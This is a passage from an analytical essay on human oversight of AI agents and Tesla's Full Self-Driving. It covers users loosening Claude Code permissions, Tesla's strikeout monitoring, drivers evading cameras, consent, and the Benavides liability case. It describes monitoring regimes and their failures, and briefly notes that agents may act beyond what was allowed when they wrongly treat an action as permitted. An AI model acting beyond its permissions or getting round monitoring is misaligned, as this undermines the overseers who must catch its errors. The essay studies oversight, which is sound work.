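A user who reads every prompt in her first week may read few of them by her twentieth, after hundreds of sessions in which nothing went wrong. An admission test can't detect this change because it happens later. A company that relies on user oversight therefore has to keep measuring how its users supervise agents, and needs a way to restrict or withdraw their access when they stop.

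### Coding-agent users loosen their settings

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its agents. New users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent in response to a message.)

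Users' settings files show the same pattern. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A narrow permission, such as one for a single test program, gives up little oversight. But 5% of active users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. Almost everyone who wrote a rule therefore seems to have written a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

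### Smarter supervision or less of it

Anthropic interprets the February figures as a change in users' strategy as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may not lose much protection by giving up the approval prompts, since Anthropic's paid testers refused few dangerous commands.

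The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for this reading than it seems, because experienced users may set longer tasks, which would give them more time to interrupt each turn. If a user interrupts 5% of turns, an equally alert user would interrupt just under 10% (1 − 0.95²) of turns twice as long.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Users said they made 32% of their interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. Others interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, only about 3% of their turns include an interruption that could be a correction.

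Both readings assume that individual users change, which may be only partly true. By default, Claude Code asked before each action at the time. Anthropic cautions, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the shift may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. People who dislike approval prompts may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

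Figures from Anthropic's public API, which developers use to build their own agents, are more worrying. Humans had some form of oversight over 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A careful supervisor would watch complex tasks more closely, but these can involve too many actions for anyone to approve each one. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, an agent is unlikely to ask about an action that it wrongly treats as already permitted.

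Neither the acceptance rate for prompts nor the interruption rate can show which reading is right unless the company knows which actions were harmful. The company could check whether people keep prompts on for a live database and switch them off only for experiments. The most convincing evidence would come from testing the same people with comparable planted errors in their first and twentieth weeks.

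### How a car monitors its driver

Full Self-Driving has no permission prompts to switch off, so Tesla monitors the driver directly. Earlier versions relied on periodic pressure on the steering wheel, and the current one relies mainly on a camera in the cabin, as TechSpot reports. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the US owner's manual, describes the sequence:

1. The camera monitors whether the driver is paying attention to the road. If it can't see her hands and arms clearly, the car periodically asks her to apply slight force to the wheel.
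2. If she repeatedly looks away, or the camera detects a handheld device, the car displays a reminder.
3. If she keeps ignoring the reminders, the warnings escalate, and the system then switches off for the rest of the drive. Tesla calls this a strikeout.
4. If she still doesn't steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.
5. After five strikeouts, the car loses Full Self-Driving and automatic steering for a week.

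Stopping can be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US crashes involving Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public can't tell whether an unresponsive driver contributed to either stop. Tesla writes in a newer edition of the manual that the car pulls over.

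The Dutch approval relies on similar monitoring. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but RDW expects them to watch the road and be ready to take the wheel at once. If a driver keeps failing to pay attention, the car must temporarily lock the system. Tesla also requires in its Dutch manual that drivers keep their hands unoccupied during hands-free driving, and it applies the same five-strikeout rule as in the United States.

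Six days after RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, the European Transport Safety Council asked it how the car determines whether the driver's hands are available and how reliably it detects an object in them (ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026)). In its public explanation in June, RDW called the monitoring "continuous and strict" but didn't say how often the monitoring misses an inattentive driver.

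### Suspension rules that have become more lenient

Tesla forgives a strikeout after three and a half days if the driver doesn't get another in that time. Taken literally, this rule would let a driver strike out every fourth day, about 91 times a year, and never have more than one on record.

The rules used to be stricter. Suspended beta testers had to wait for a later software update to regain access until late 2022, when Tesla switched to a two-week suspension, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta Strikeouts Now Last 2 Weeks* (2023). Tesla began forgiving one strikeout a week in May 2024 and one every three and a half days in September 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025).

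Tesla made the latest change for safety. According to TeslaMagz, some drivers were switching the system off to use their phones without risking a strikeout, which Tesla considers less safe than leaving it on. This is a real drawback of strict monitoring. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* puts the crash risk of reading or writing texts while driving at six times the normal level. Tesla could forgive isolated lapses quickly without overlooking a driver who strikes out twice a week if it also counted strikeouts over several months.

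How closely the car monitors a driver now depends partly on the driving style she chooses. A software update in mid-2026 made monitoring stricter in the faster styles, and testing found that the car was quick to warn drivers in "Mad Max" and far more lenient in "Standard" (Tesletter's *Issue 412*). Some difference makes sense because faster driving leaves less time to react. But a driver who gets few warnings may be attentive or may just be using a lenient setting.

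### Drivers who defeat the monitoring

Some Tesla owners evade the monitoring entirely. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes people who post videos of themselves sleeping, playing games or watching television while the car drives. In September, a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works, after people filmed 43 drivers asleep (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). By November there were dozens of such cases in the United States and Canada, according to *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026).

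These videos don't show how common the problem is, and some may be staged. Still, sleep ought to be the easiest kind of inattention to detect. Tesla told European regulators that drivers have 67% fewer "fatigue events" on highways with the system on than when driving manually, and took this as evidence that the monitoring works. If that count comes from the monitoring system itself, it leaves out every sleeping driver the system missed.

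Deliberate evasion needs a different response from slipping attention. A reminder or more practice may help an inattentive driver, but a driver who sets out to fool the camera already knows what Tesla expects. Tesla reserves the right to permanently disable the feature if a driver uses a device designed to circumvent the monitoring.

### Signals worth recording

Driver monitoring would measure only where the driver looks, even if nobody could fool it. Euro NCAP (2024), the European car safety programme, distinguishes "owl" movements, where the driver turns her head away from the road, from "lizard" movements, where she moves mostly her eyes. Some test-track drivers hit an obstacle they were watching, so a company also needs records of what users do when the system makes a mistake.

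| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glances away from the road of more than two seconds | Drivers who would notice a fast error too late | It misses drivers who watch the error and wait |
| Time between the car's error and the driver's takeover | Whether she acts in time | The company must also find the errors that nobody corrected |
| Refusals of risky prompts compared with harmless ones | Whether the user tells them apart | Risky prompts are rare, so one user's figure takes months to mean much |
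| Breadth of standing permissions | How much the agent does unseen | A broad permission may be harmless in a test project |
| Work that the user undoes later | Errors that got past her at first | It leaves out silent errors that she never finds |

The two-second threshold comes from a 2006 study of ordinary driving, cited by ETSC, in which longer glances at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The company should also record how far into the session each prompt appeared, because users catch less as a session goes on.

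Tesla already collects a useful signal by letting drivers use the main screen to select why they took over, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*. But the same update also displays the distance a driver has gone without intervening and her longest streak. A driver who is 400 miles into a streak has a small extra reason to wait to see if the car will brake. It would be better to display the number of errors she has caught.

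### When to withdraw access

A policy for withdrawing access should distinguish between a single lapse, repeated lapses, and deliberate evasion. The thresholds below are untested suggestions.

| What the company observes | Response | How the user regains full access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One lapse, such as a strikeout or approval of a planted harmful command | Show her what she missed | She never loses it |
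| Ten strikeouts in 90 days, or two failed retests in a row | Suspend the driving feature, or stop the agent from deleting files and reaching live systems | More practice, then a new test |
| Deliberate defeat of the monitoring | Suspend at once | A successful appeal; permanent loss if she does it again |

Under the second rule, the driver who strikes out every fourth day would lose access in just over five weeks.

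The policy requires two failed retests before suspension because a good overseer can easily fail one through bad luck. On the test with ten planted errors described earlier, 12% of users who catch 80% of errors would fail. If the company retested them every three months and suspended them after any failure, it would wrongly suspend about 40% of these good overseers at least once a year. If it immediately gave a second test to everyone who failed, and suspended only those who failed both, it would suspend about 1.4% of the good overseers per round. It would still suspend about 90% of users who catch 40% of errors.

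Users need to know how close they are to losing access. Tesla does this well by showing drivers on the car's screen how many strikeouts remain before a suspension. But Tesla counts strikeouts per vehicle, so a careful owner can lose the feature because of her son's driving, and the manual describes no way to appeal. Counting per driver would be fairer, though the car would have to identify the driver. A user who appeals should see the evidence against her, such as the camera clip or the command she approved, and a person should decide the appeal. If the evidence suggests that a driver was asleep, she should stay suspended during the appeal, because her driving puts other people at risk.

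Companies that make agents can often restrict what an agent can do instead of suspending the customer. Anthropic does something similar for every user of auto mode, which disables standing permissions that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code and restores them when the user leaves that mode. A company could also make broad permissions expire after a month, so that users who have forgotten granting them have to decide again.

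Another of Anthropic's rules is harder to defend. After the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to decide while the agent keeps attempting actions that look dangerous, even though she probably judges them less accurately than the check does. Pausing the agent and explaining the blocked actions in plain language would give her a better chance of deciding correctly.

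Suspending users conflicts with selling subscriptions. Tesla's spring 2026 update let owners subscribe to Full Self-Driving with one tap (S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla launches Spring Update 2026 software with ‘Hey Grok’ and more*), and Tesla both collects the payments and decides whom to suspend. If it stops charging suspended customers, each suspension costs it revenue. If it keeps charging them, more of them will cancel. The heaviest users have the most opportunities to lapse and may also be the most loyal customers. There is no evidence in the record that Tesla relaxed its rules for commercial reasons, but outsiders can't rule it out. A company can reduce the suspicion by fixing its thresholds before launch, leaving suspensions to staff without sales targets, and publishing how many users it suspends.

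### Monthly reports to the Dutch regulator

A regulator can also monitor the company. European rules require Tesla to report safety-critical incidents to RDW and to submit performance reports at least once a year, according to Electrek (2026). For now, RDW requires the performance reports monthly, and it can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla if the data justify it.

By 1 December 2026, the Dutch vehicle regulator RDW had recorded no relevant incidents with Tesla's FSD that required the regulator to intervene, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). The system was by then authorised in eleven other EU countries. NodoZone points out that the car may still have made errors and drivers may still have had to take over. The update did not include the distance driven with the system on or how often drivers intervened.

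Incident counts would also be slow to show that drivers were paying less attention. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 80%, twice as many errors would get through. Suppose this raised the expected number of crashes from one a month to two. Even at the old rate, about a quarter of months would have two or more crashes, so RDW might need many months to notice the change. Warnings, strikeouts and takeovers are far more common than crashes and would show a change sooner, especially if Tesla reported them by each driver's time with the system.

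In April, ETSC asked RDW how it had assessed the risk that drivers come to rely too heavily on the system over weeks and months. The first Dutch users have now had the system for more than 30 weeks, so Tesla could compare their takeovers and warnings in the first week with those in the thirtieth.

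## Getting informed consent from users and bystanders

A user takes on the job of catching errors when she accepts the product's terms, usually by clicking a button. In medicine and research, agreement counts as informed consent only if it meets five conditions. The person must receive the facts that matter to the decision (disclosure), understand them (understanding), decide without undue pressure (voluntariness), be able to weigh the decision (capacity), and be able to change her mind later without penalty (freedom to withdraw).

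A customer who agrees to supervise an AI system has little idea how well people like her do that job, and if she does it badly, she may also hurt other people. Both are reasons to ask more of her than of someone buying a ladder, who can see how high it is.

### What a click establishes

A click doesn't show that the user read the terms, let alone understood them, and Tesla's two-question quiz adds only a little evidence. Companies also emphasise the wrong text. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* puts the limits on the company's liability in capitals, "to make sure that you see it". The advice to check the agent's actions independently, which is the user's job, is in ordinary type seven sections earlier.

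A customer who dislikes the terms can refuse the product, but she will probably find similar terms elsewhere. Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents owe their users, compared the terms of four consumer AI products, including Claude and ChatGPT. All four implicitly left the risk with the user, and paying for a subscription made no real difference. Employees may have even less choice. OpenAI enables dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, and its *Service terms* leave the employer to obtain any consent needed from staff, who may not feel free to refuse. Some Tesla owners faced a different pressure, because they had already paid for the option when they saw the beta's warning.

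Terms of service usually treat capacity to consent as a matter of minimum age, which is at least 18 for Anthropic's products. But the capacity to consent differs from the capacity to supervise. A 93-year-old may understand the risk of supervising a self-driving car and still brake too late. A company can respect an older customer's right to decide while telling her how often drivers her age correct the car's errors in time.

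A Claude subscriber can withdraw her consent by closing her account whenever she likes, though Anthropic generally doesn't refund what she has paid. Keeping her consent informed is harder, because she agrees once and the product keeps changing. Anthropic may update its software without advance notice, and it treats continued use as agreement to new terms. If an update lets the agent do something new, she has to supervise actions she hadn't considered when she agreed. China's February 2025 notice on driver assistance is stricter. According to CMS, it requires carmakers to tell owners what each remote update will change and get their confirmation before installing it.

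### Four notices compared

In October 2020, Tesla showed its first beta testers an unusually frank warning, which the car-buying guide Edmunds reproduced. Anthropic describes the user's duty on the security page for Claude Code, and OpenAI added a section on dots to its service terms. Under a California law in force since January 2025, hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their care must say so and explain how to reach a human.

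| Notice | What it tells the reader | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla's beta warning | The car "may do the wrong thing at the worst time"; "Do not become complacent" | How often drivers fail to stop the car's errors, and that some errors leave too little time |
| Claude Code's security page | "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval" | How rarely people refuse a dangerous command |
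| OpenAI's terms for dots | The user must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences" | How much oversight is appropriate, and how many errors get past users who provide it |
| A California hospital's notice | AI wrote the message, and a human is available | How often such messages are wrong |

Tesla's warning is the bluntest of the four and probably the easiest to understand, but it tells drivers not to become complacent as if they could simply decide not to. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained watching applies even to highly motivated people, so a careful owner could resolve to obey the warning without knowing that she is likely to fail.

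Anthropic has less excuse for the omission, because it measured the rate and published it elsewhere. Its paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. The security page mentions "prompt fatigue" only to say that lists of pre-approved commands can reduce it. A developer who is inclined to choose manual approval for a risky job because she believes her own review is safer should see both figures together before she decides.

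OpenAI's word "appropriate" leaves the hardest judgement to the user. She can't tell whether checking her dot's work once a week is enough unless she knows how often it makes mistakes and how many of them people notice.

Under the California law, a hospital doesn't have to give the notice if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. This exception makes sense if review reliably removes errors, but in most of the experiments on diagnostic advice, clinicians missed at least a third of the wrong advice they received. The law also covers only messages, so it doesn't require a hospital to tell a patient that software helped to read her mammogram.

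A company that has never measured its users' catch rate can at least say so. Publishing a rate won't inform everyone, because many readers will assume it describes other people. The programmers who missed silent errors were nearly as confident as those who fixed them. A user would find it harder to dismiss her own result, shown to her after a practice session.

### Names and advertisements that contradict the warning

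Tesla's website gave customers a different impression from the beta warning. From May 2021, it described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). After the DMV brought a case in November 2023, Tesla replaced the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

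In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's conclusion that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. The judge reasoned, as quoted in the Daily Dot, that a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with Full Self-Driving Capability can travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention", and that this belief is wrong both technically and legally. Tesla had argued that the department had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016 (Electrek, 2026). That may be a complaint about the department's delay, but it is not evidence that buyers understood the names.

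The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla phased the name out and avoided the suspension.

The word "Supervised" tells buyers that someone must watch the car, but it follows a name that suggests the opposite. Tesla can evidently choose a plainer name when it needs a regulator's goodwill. In October 2026 it began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, while keeping the old name in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). 24matins' *Tesla : un changement de nom* (2026) reports that Germany had obtained the change and promised to support quick approval across Europe. Tesla had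 already switched to "Advanced Driver Assistance Function" in China in March 2025, according to Bloomberg's *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*.

A better name makes the disclosure more honest, but may not make drivers much better at catching errors. Russell and colleagues found that high expectations had no measurable effect on how fast drivers responded. After a few months, an owner's uneventful trips probably influence her expectations more than the name does.

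Agent makers also send mixed messages. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the launch page of 29 September 2026, describes agents "built to handle everything" and assures users that they are always in control. The next day, *GPT Builder Sole Responsibility For Content*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded the new section making users responsible for overseeing their dots. A customer who believes a dot handles everything has little reason to expect to have to check its work.

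### Pedestrians, patients and correspondents

Users can at least read the warnings, but Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech* (2020) called other motorists, pedestrians and cyclists "unwitting subjects" of Tesla's experiment. It also pointed to the risk of validating the software with customers instead of trained safety drivers.

Patients are in a similar position. OpenAI tells clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare not to rely "primarily or solely" on its output. This wording is close to the condition for exempting decision-support software from US medical device rules. The hospital accepts these terms, but patients normally never see them, even though they suffer if a clinician relies on the output anyway.

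Agents that read users' inboxes also read messages from their friends, doctors and colleagues. Anthropic handles this by having users promise that they have "all rights, licenses, and permissions" needed to process what they submit and to take actions. Few users ask everyone who has written to them before connecting an inbox, so most promise that they have permission they never got.

Critics argue that public testing amounts to research on people who have not consented. A company knows that its system still makes dangerous errors and releases it partly to find them, which exposes bystanders to a risk of serious injury. Bystanders can't tell which cars are part of the test, can't avoid it without staying off the road, and may never benefit from the product. A medical researcher who exposed people to a comparable risk would normally need their consent, and a commercial motive doesn't make the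 risk smaller.

The usual reply is that new drivers and new products always impose some risk on bystanders. A learner may brake late or a new type of tyre may fail, and nobody asks pedestrians for their consent. If every bystander had to consent, nobody could drive. People accept such risks partly because they impose similar ones on others.

This reply answers the demand for individual consent, but a company still has to show that the new risk is comparable to the familiar ones. Learners practise under supervision and have to pass a test before driving alone, and insurers know roughly how often new drivers crash. When the beta began, Tesla had published no crash rate for customers supervising its system. A faulty update can also change overnight how thousands of cars drive, as happened in October 2021.

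Although a public authority can't consent on a pedestrian's behalf, it can protect her by refusing to allow a bad risk. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains that European authorities must approve a vehicle before it goes on the road, whereas US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. RDW examined Tesla's driver-assistance system for more than a year and a half, and EU-wide approval requires a majority vote of the member states. Prior approval protects bystanders better than a warning they never see, provided that the authority assesses how well ordinary customers supervise the system as well as how well the car drives.

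### When research-ethics rules apply

The main US rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, require an ethics board to review a study in advance. Researchers must normally tell participants about the foreseeable risks and let them leave without penalty. The rules apply to research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds, and some universities apply them to all their studies. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

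Product releases usually fall outside the Common Rule because the company pays for the release itself and wants to sell or improve a product more than to contribute to general knowledge. NHTSA funded the study by Russell and colleagues, so the rule covered 96 people driving on a closed road with an experimenter ready to step in but, oddly, not the 160,000 owners who had Tesla's beta on public roads by September 2022.

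The FDA has its own rules on consent and ethics review for clinical investigations of drugs and devices, whoever funds them. But decision-support software that the law doesn't count as a device can also fall outside these rules. In that case, a hospital needs an ethics review to compare two groups of patients for a federally funded study, but may not need one to switch on the same software for everyone.

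Extending the Common Rule to product tests would protect bystanders less than it seems. The rule covers people if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them or using identifiable private records, so a pedestrian near a test car probably doesn't qualify. A review board can also waive consent if the risk to each participant is minimal (roughly, no greater than the risks of daily life) and other conditions hold.

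Even if pedestrians did count as participants, a test could meet the minimal-risk condition and still injure people. Suppose 10,000 test cars drive ten million miles a month in a region with ten million residents, and injure 12 bystanders where ordinary drivers would have injured ten. Each resident's added risk is only one in five million a month, but two more people are hurt every month. A board reviewing such a test should therefore consider the total expected harm, and require the company to stop if injuries exceed a limit set in advance.

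### China's limits on testing with customers

China has restricted how carmakers test driver assistance with customers. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed and killed three people, seconds after its driver had taken over from the driver-assist system. On 16 April, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met with nearly 60 representatives of the car industry. Carmakers now need approval to use remote updates to test and improve driver assistance in cars they have already delivered, according to a transcript that Reuters saw and one attendee confirmed (GDN Online). They must first test the update enough to verify that it is reliable.

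A single anonymous source familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that officials also told carmakers not to hold test events with customers before a product is final, so this claim is less certain. Li Auto and Xpeng had invited thousands of users to such events. In its milder public statement, the ministry told carmakers to test rigorously, define their systems' limits and inform consumers without exaggeration (Xiao, 2025, *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*).

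Carmakers in China can still seek approval for public testing, so the title of ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) is too sweeping. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) more accurately describes a ban on unregulated public testing. Under the February notice, an update that leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged needs only a filing. The policy has since become part of a broader system. The mandatory standard due in January 2027 provides for track tests, road trials and a review of documents, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

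Bystanders gain from this because fewer unfinished systems reach the road, but the carmaker finds rare errors more slowly. If an error occurs once in a million miles, test drivers in 50 cars, each covering 10,000 miles a month, will encounter it about once every two months. If 100,000 customers each drive 1,000 miles a month, they will encounter it about 100 times a month, and some of those customers will fail to stop it.

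Carmakers can get some of that experience without the danger by running new software in the background of customers' cars and recording where it would have driven differently. But this can't show whether customers would have caught the software's errors, so somebody still has to test that on a closed course or in a simulator. Approval also doesn't amount to consent, since Chinese pedestrians have no more individual say than American ones.

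### A model disclosure (illustrative)

The maker of an agent could cover all five elements in about 100 words on a separate screen, shown before the user grants a risky permission. The practice session tests her understanding and shows her how well she can supervise. The figures here are invented.

> If you turn this on, the agent can delete files and send email. About 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. In our tests, customers like you missed 60 of every 100 harmful actions, and most felt sure they had missed none. Our automated check stops many of the actions people miss, but not all. Mistakes can also hurt people whose messages or files you share. You can refuse this, or turn it off at any time, and keep everything else. We will ask again if an update changes these risks. We sometimes insert harmless test errors. Before you decide, we will give you a 20-minute practice session and show you what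 you missed.

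## Who is liable when the user misses an error

A customer who accepts a disclosure like that one doesn't necessarily pay for every error she misses, because legal liability for the damage is determined separately and can be divided among several parties. An injured person has several routes to compensation, and *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about a fatal Autopilot crash, tested most of them.

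| Route | What the injured person must show | What became of it in *Benavides* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The user took less care than a reasonable person would, and this caused the harm | The victims sued the driver separately, and he settled |
| Design defect | The product was unreasonably dangerous as designed | It went to the jury |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger that was not obvious | It went to the jury |
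| Misrepresentation | The company made a false statement on which somebody relied | The judge dismissed it |
| Breach of contract | The company broke a promise to its customer | The victims were bystanders and had no contract with Tesla |

A disclaimer in the terms of service can reduce the damages a customer recovers, but it doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it, such as a pedestrian. US courts also rarely let a company disclaim liability for physically injuring a consumer.

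Under comparative fault, the jury gives each party a percentage of the blame, and what a company owes depends on who is claiming. If a Florida jury finds a driver 67% to blame for an accident and a company 33%, the company pays 33% of an injured bystander's compensation. It pays nothing for the driver's own injuries, because a 2023 Florida law bars most claims by people who are mainly to blame for their own harm.

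### Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot's top speed on that road was 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

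The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds away at his speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alert and did not brake. The two sides disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

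In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 strikeouts for ignoring Autopilot's warnings. He often cleared them by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again. On the day of the crash, he had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second. Tesla had recorded all this but had not retrained him or significantly restricted his use of the feature.

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn because everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Beth Bloom thought the question was instead whether drivers know it is dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes. He also knew that he was responsible for the car, but a driver can know this and still trust the system to prevent a crash.

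The judge also found that the messages on the car's display were closer to instructions than to warnings. They told the driver to keep his hands on the wheel but not that he might kill someone if he didn't. The owner's manual did give the consequences, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, failing to read the manual would normally defeat the claim, but this manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and the judge let the jury decide whether Tesla had made it too hard to find. A company that puts its most explicit warning on a help page also risks a jury deciding that the warning was too hard to find.

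In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). It valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share is $42.57 million, of which about $19.5 million goes to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its conduct. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026).

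### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supported" it, as Stempel reported for Reuters. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling has been reported since.

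Most of the money at stake is punitive damages, which Florida generally caps at three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters want the court to apply it only to Tesla's share. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that under the judge's method, a company that was 1% to blame for a $1 million loss could owe $10,000 in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. It also argues that the US Constitution may limit the punitive damages to the amount of the compensatory damages.

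| Possible outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The court upholds the judgment | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| It applies the threefold cap to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| It limits punishment to the amount of the compensation | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| It strikes out the punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| It rules that Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

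It could also order a new trial or reduce the compensation. Tesla's best argument against any punitive damages is *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow them over another Autopilot crash. The court reasoned that Autopilot met industry standards and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to void the verdict or cut the punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assist systems stalled in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

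### Whether a company must plan for inattention

Both sides in *Benavides* accept that some drivers will stop paying attention. They disagree about what a carmaker has to do about it.

The victims argued that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness. They said a driver's negligence excuses the company only if it is "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre", and official investigators had been warning for years that Autopilot made drivers complacent. In their view, Tesla should have confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, watched the driver with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Cadillac's rival system, Super Cruise, already worked only on suitable roads.

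Tesla (2025) replied in its motion for a new trial that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Some drivers have always been careless, and any safety feature may embolden a few of them while protecting many others. According to Tesla, no car sold in 2019 had all three of the features the victims wanted, and none could have prevented this crash. The Chamber of Commerce adds that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more phantom braking. It also warns that if carmakers become liable for adding some safety technology but not all of it, their safest legal choice is to add none.

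The worry about innovation is partly valid, particularly for features that were rare or unproven in 2019. It applies much less to another proposal, from one of the victims' experts, to disable the automatic steering for a week after three forced shut-offs. This would have taken nothing away from attentive drivers. Tesla has since adopted a similar rule, and another expert thought it would probably have suspended McGee before the crash.

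Tesla's argument about causation is harder to answer. The experts conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and run the stop sign in a car without Autopilot, as other drivers have at that junction. Nobody can know whether he would have, so the jury had to judge whether the system had made him more careless. The 33% of the fault it assigned to Tesla is a judgment about one crash and doesn't mean that Autopilot causes a third of such accidents.

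Juries have also sided with Tesla. In 2023, Tesla won the first trial over a death linked to Autopilot after blaming "classic human error" (Fortune, 2023). The driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these cases with a third-party victim. A jury may well be more willing to compensate someone who had no part in the driving. After the Katy crash of June 2026, the family of the woman who died in her home sued both Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

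Misrepresentation claims are harder to win because someone usually must have relied on the false statement. McGee testified that Elon Musk's claims had not influenced his purchase, and Stempel (2025) reported that the judge dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled that buyers of Full Self-Driving could not sue as a class because they could not prove that all of them had seen the same statement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

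A claim about a single driver can still proceed. The family of a man who died when his Tesla hit a parked fire engine in 2023 sued over the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements. A California judge allowed the fraud claim to go ahead, and Tesla settled in September 2026, before a jury could hear it (IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026)).

### The Tempe crash and the moral crumple zone

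On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was an employee. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone, though her lawyers said that she was only listening to it.

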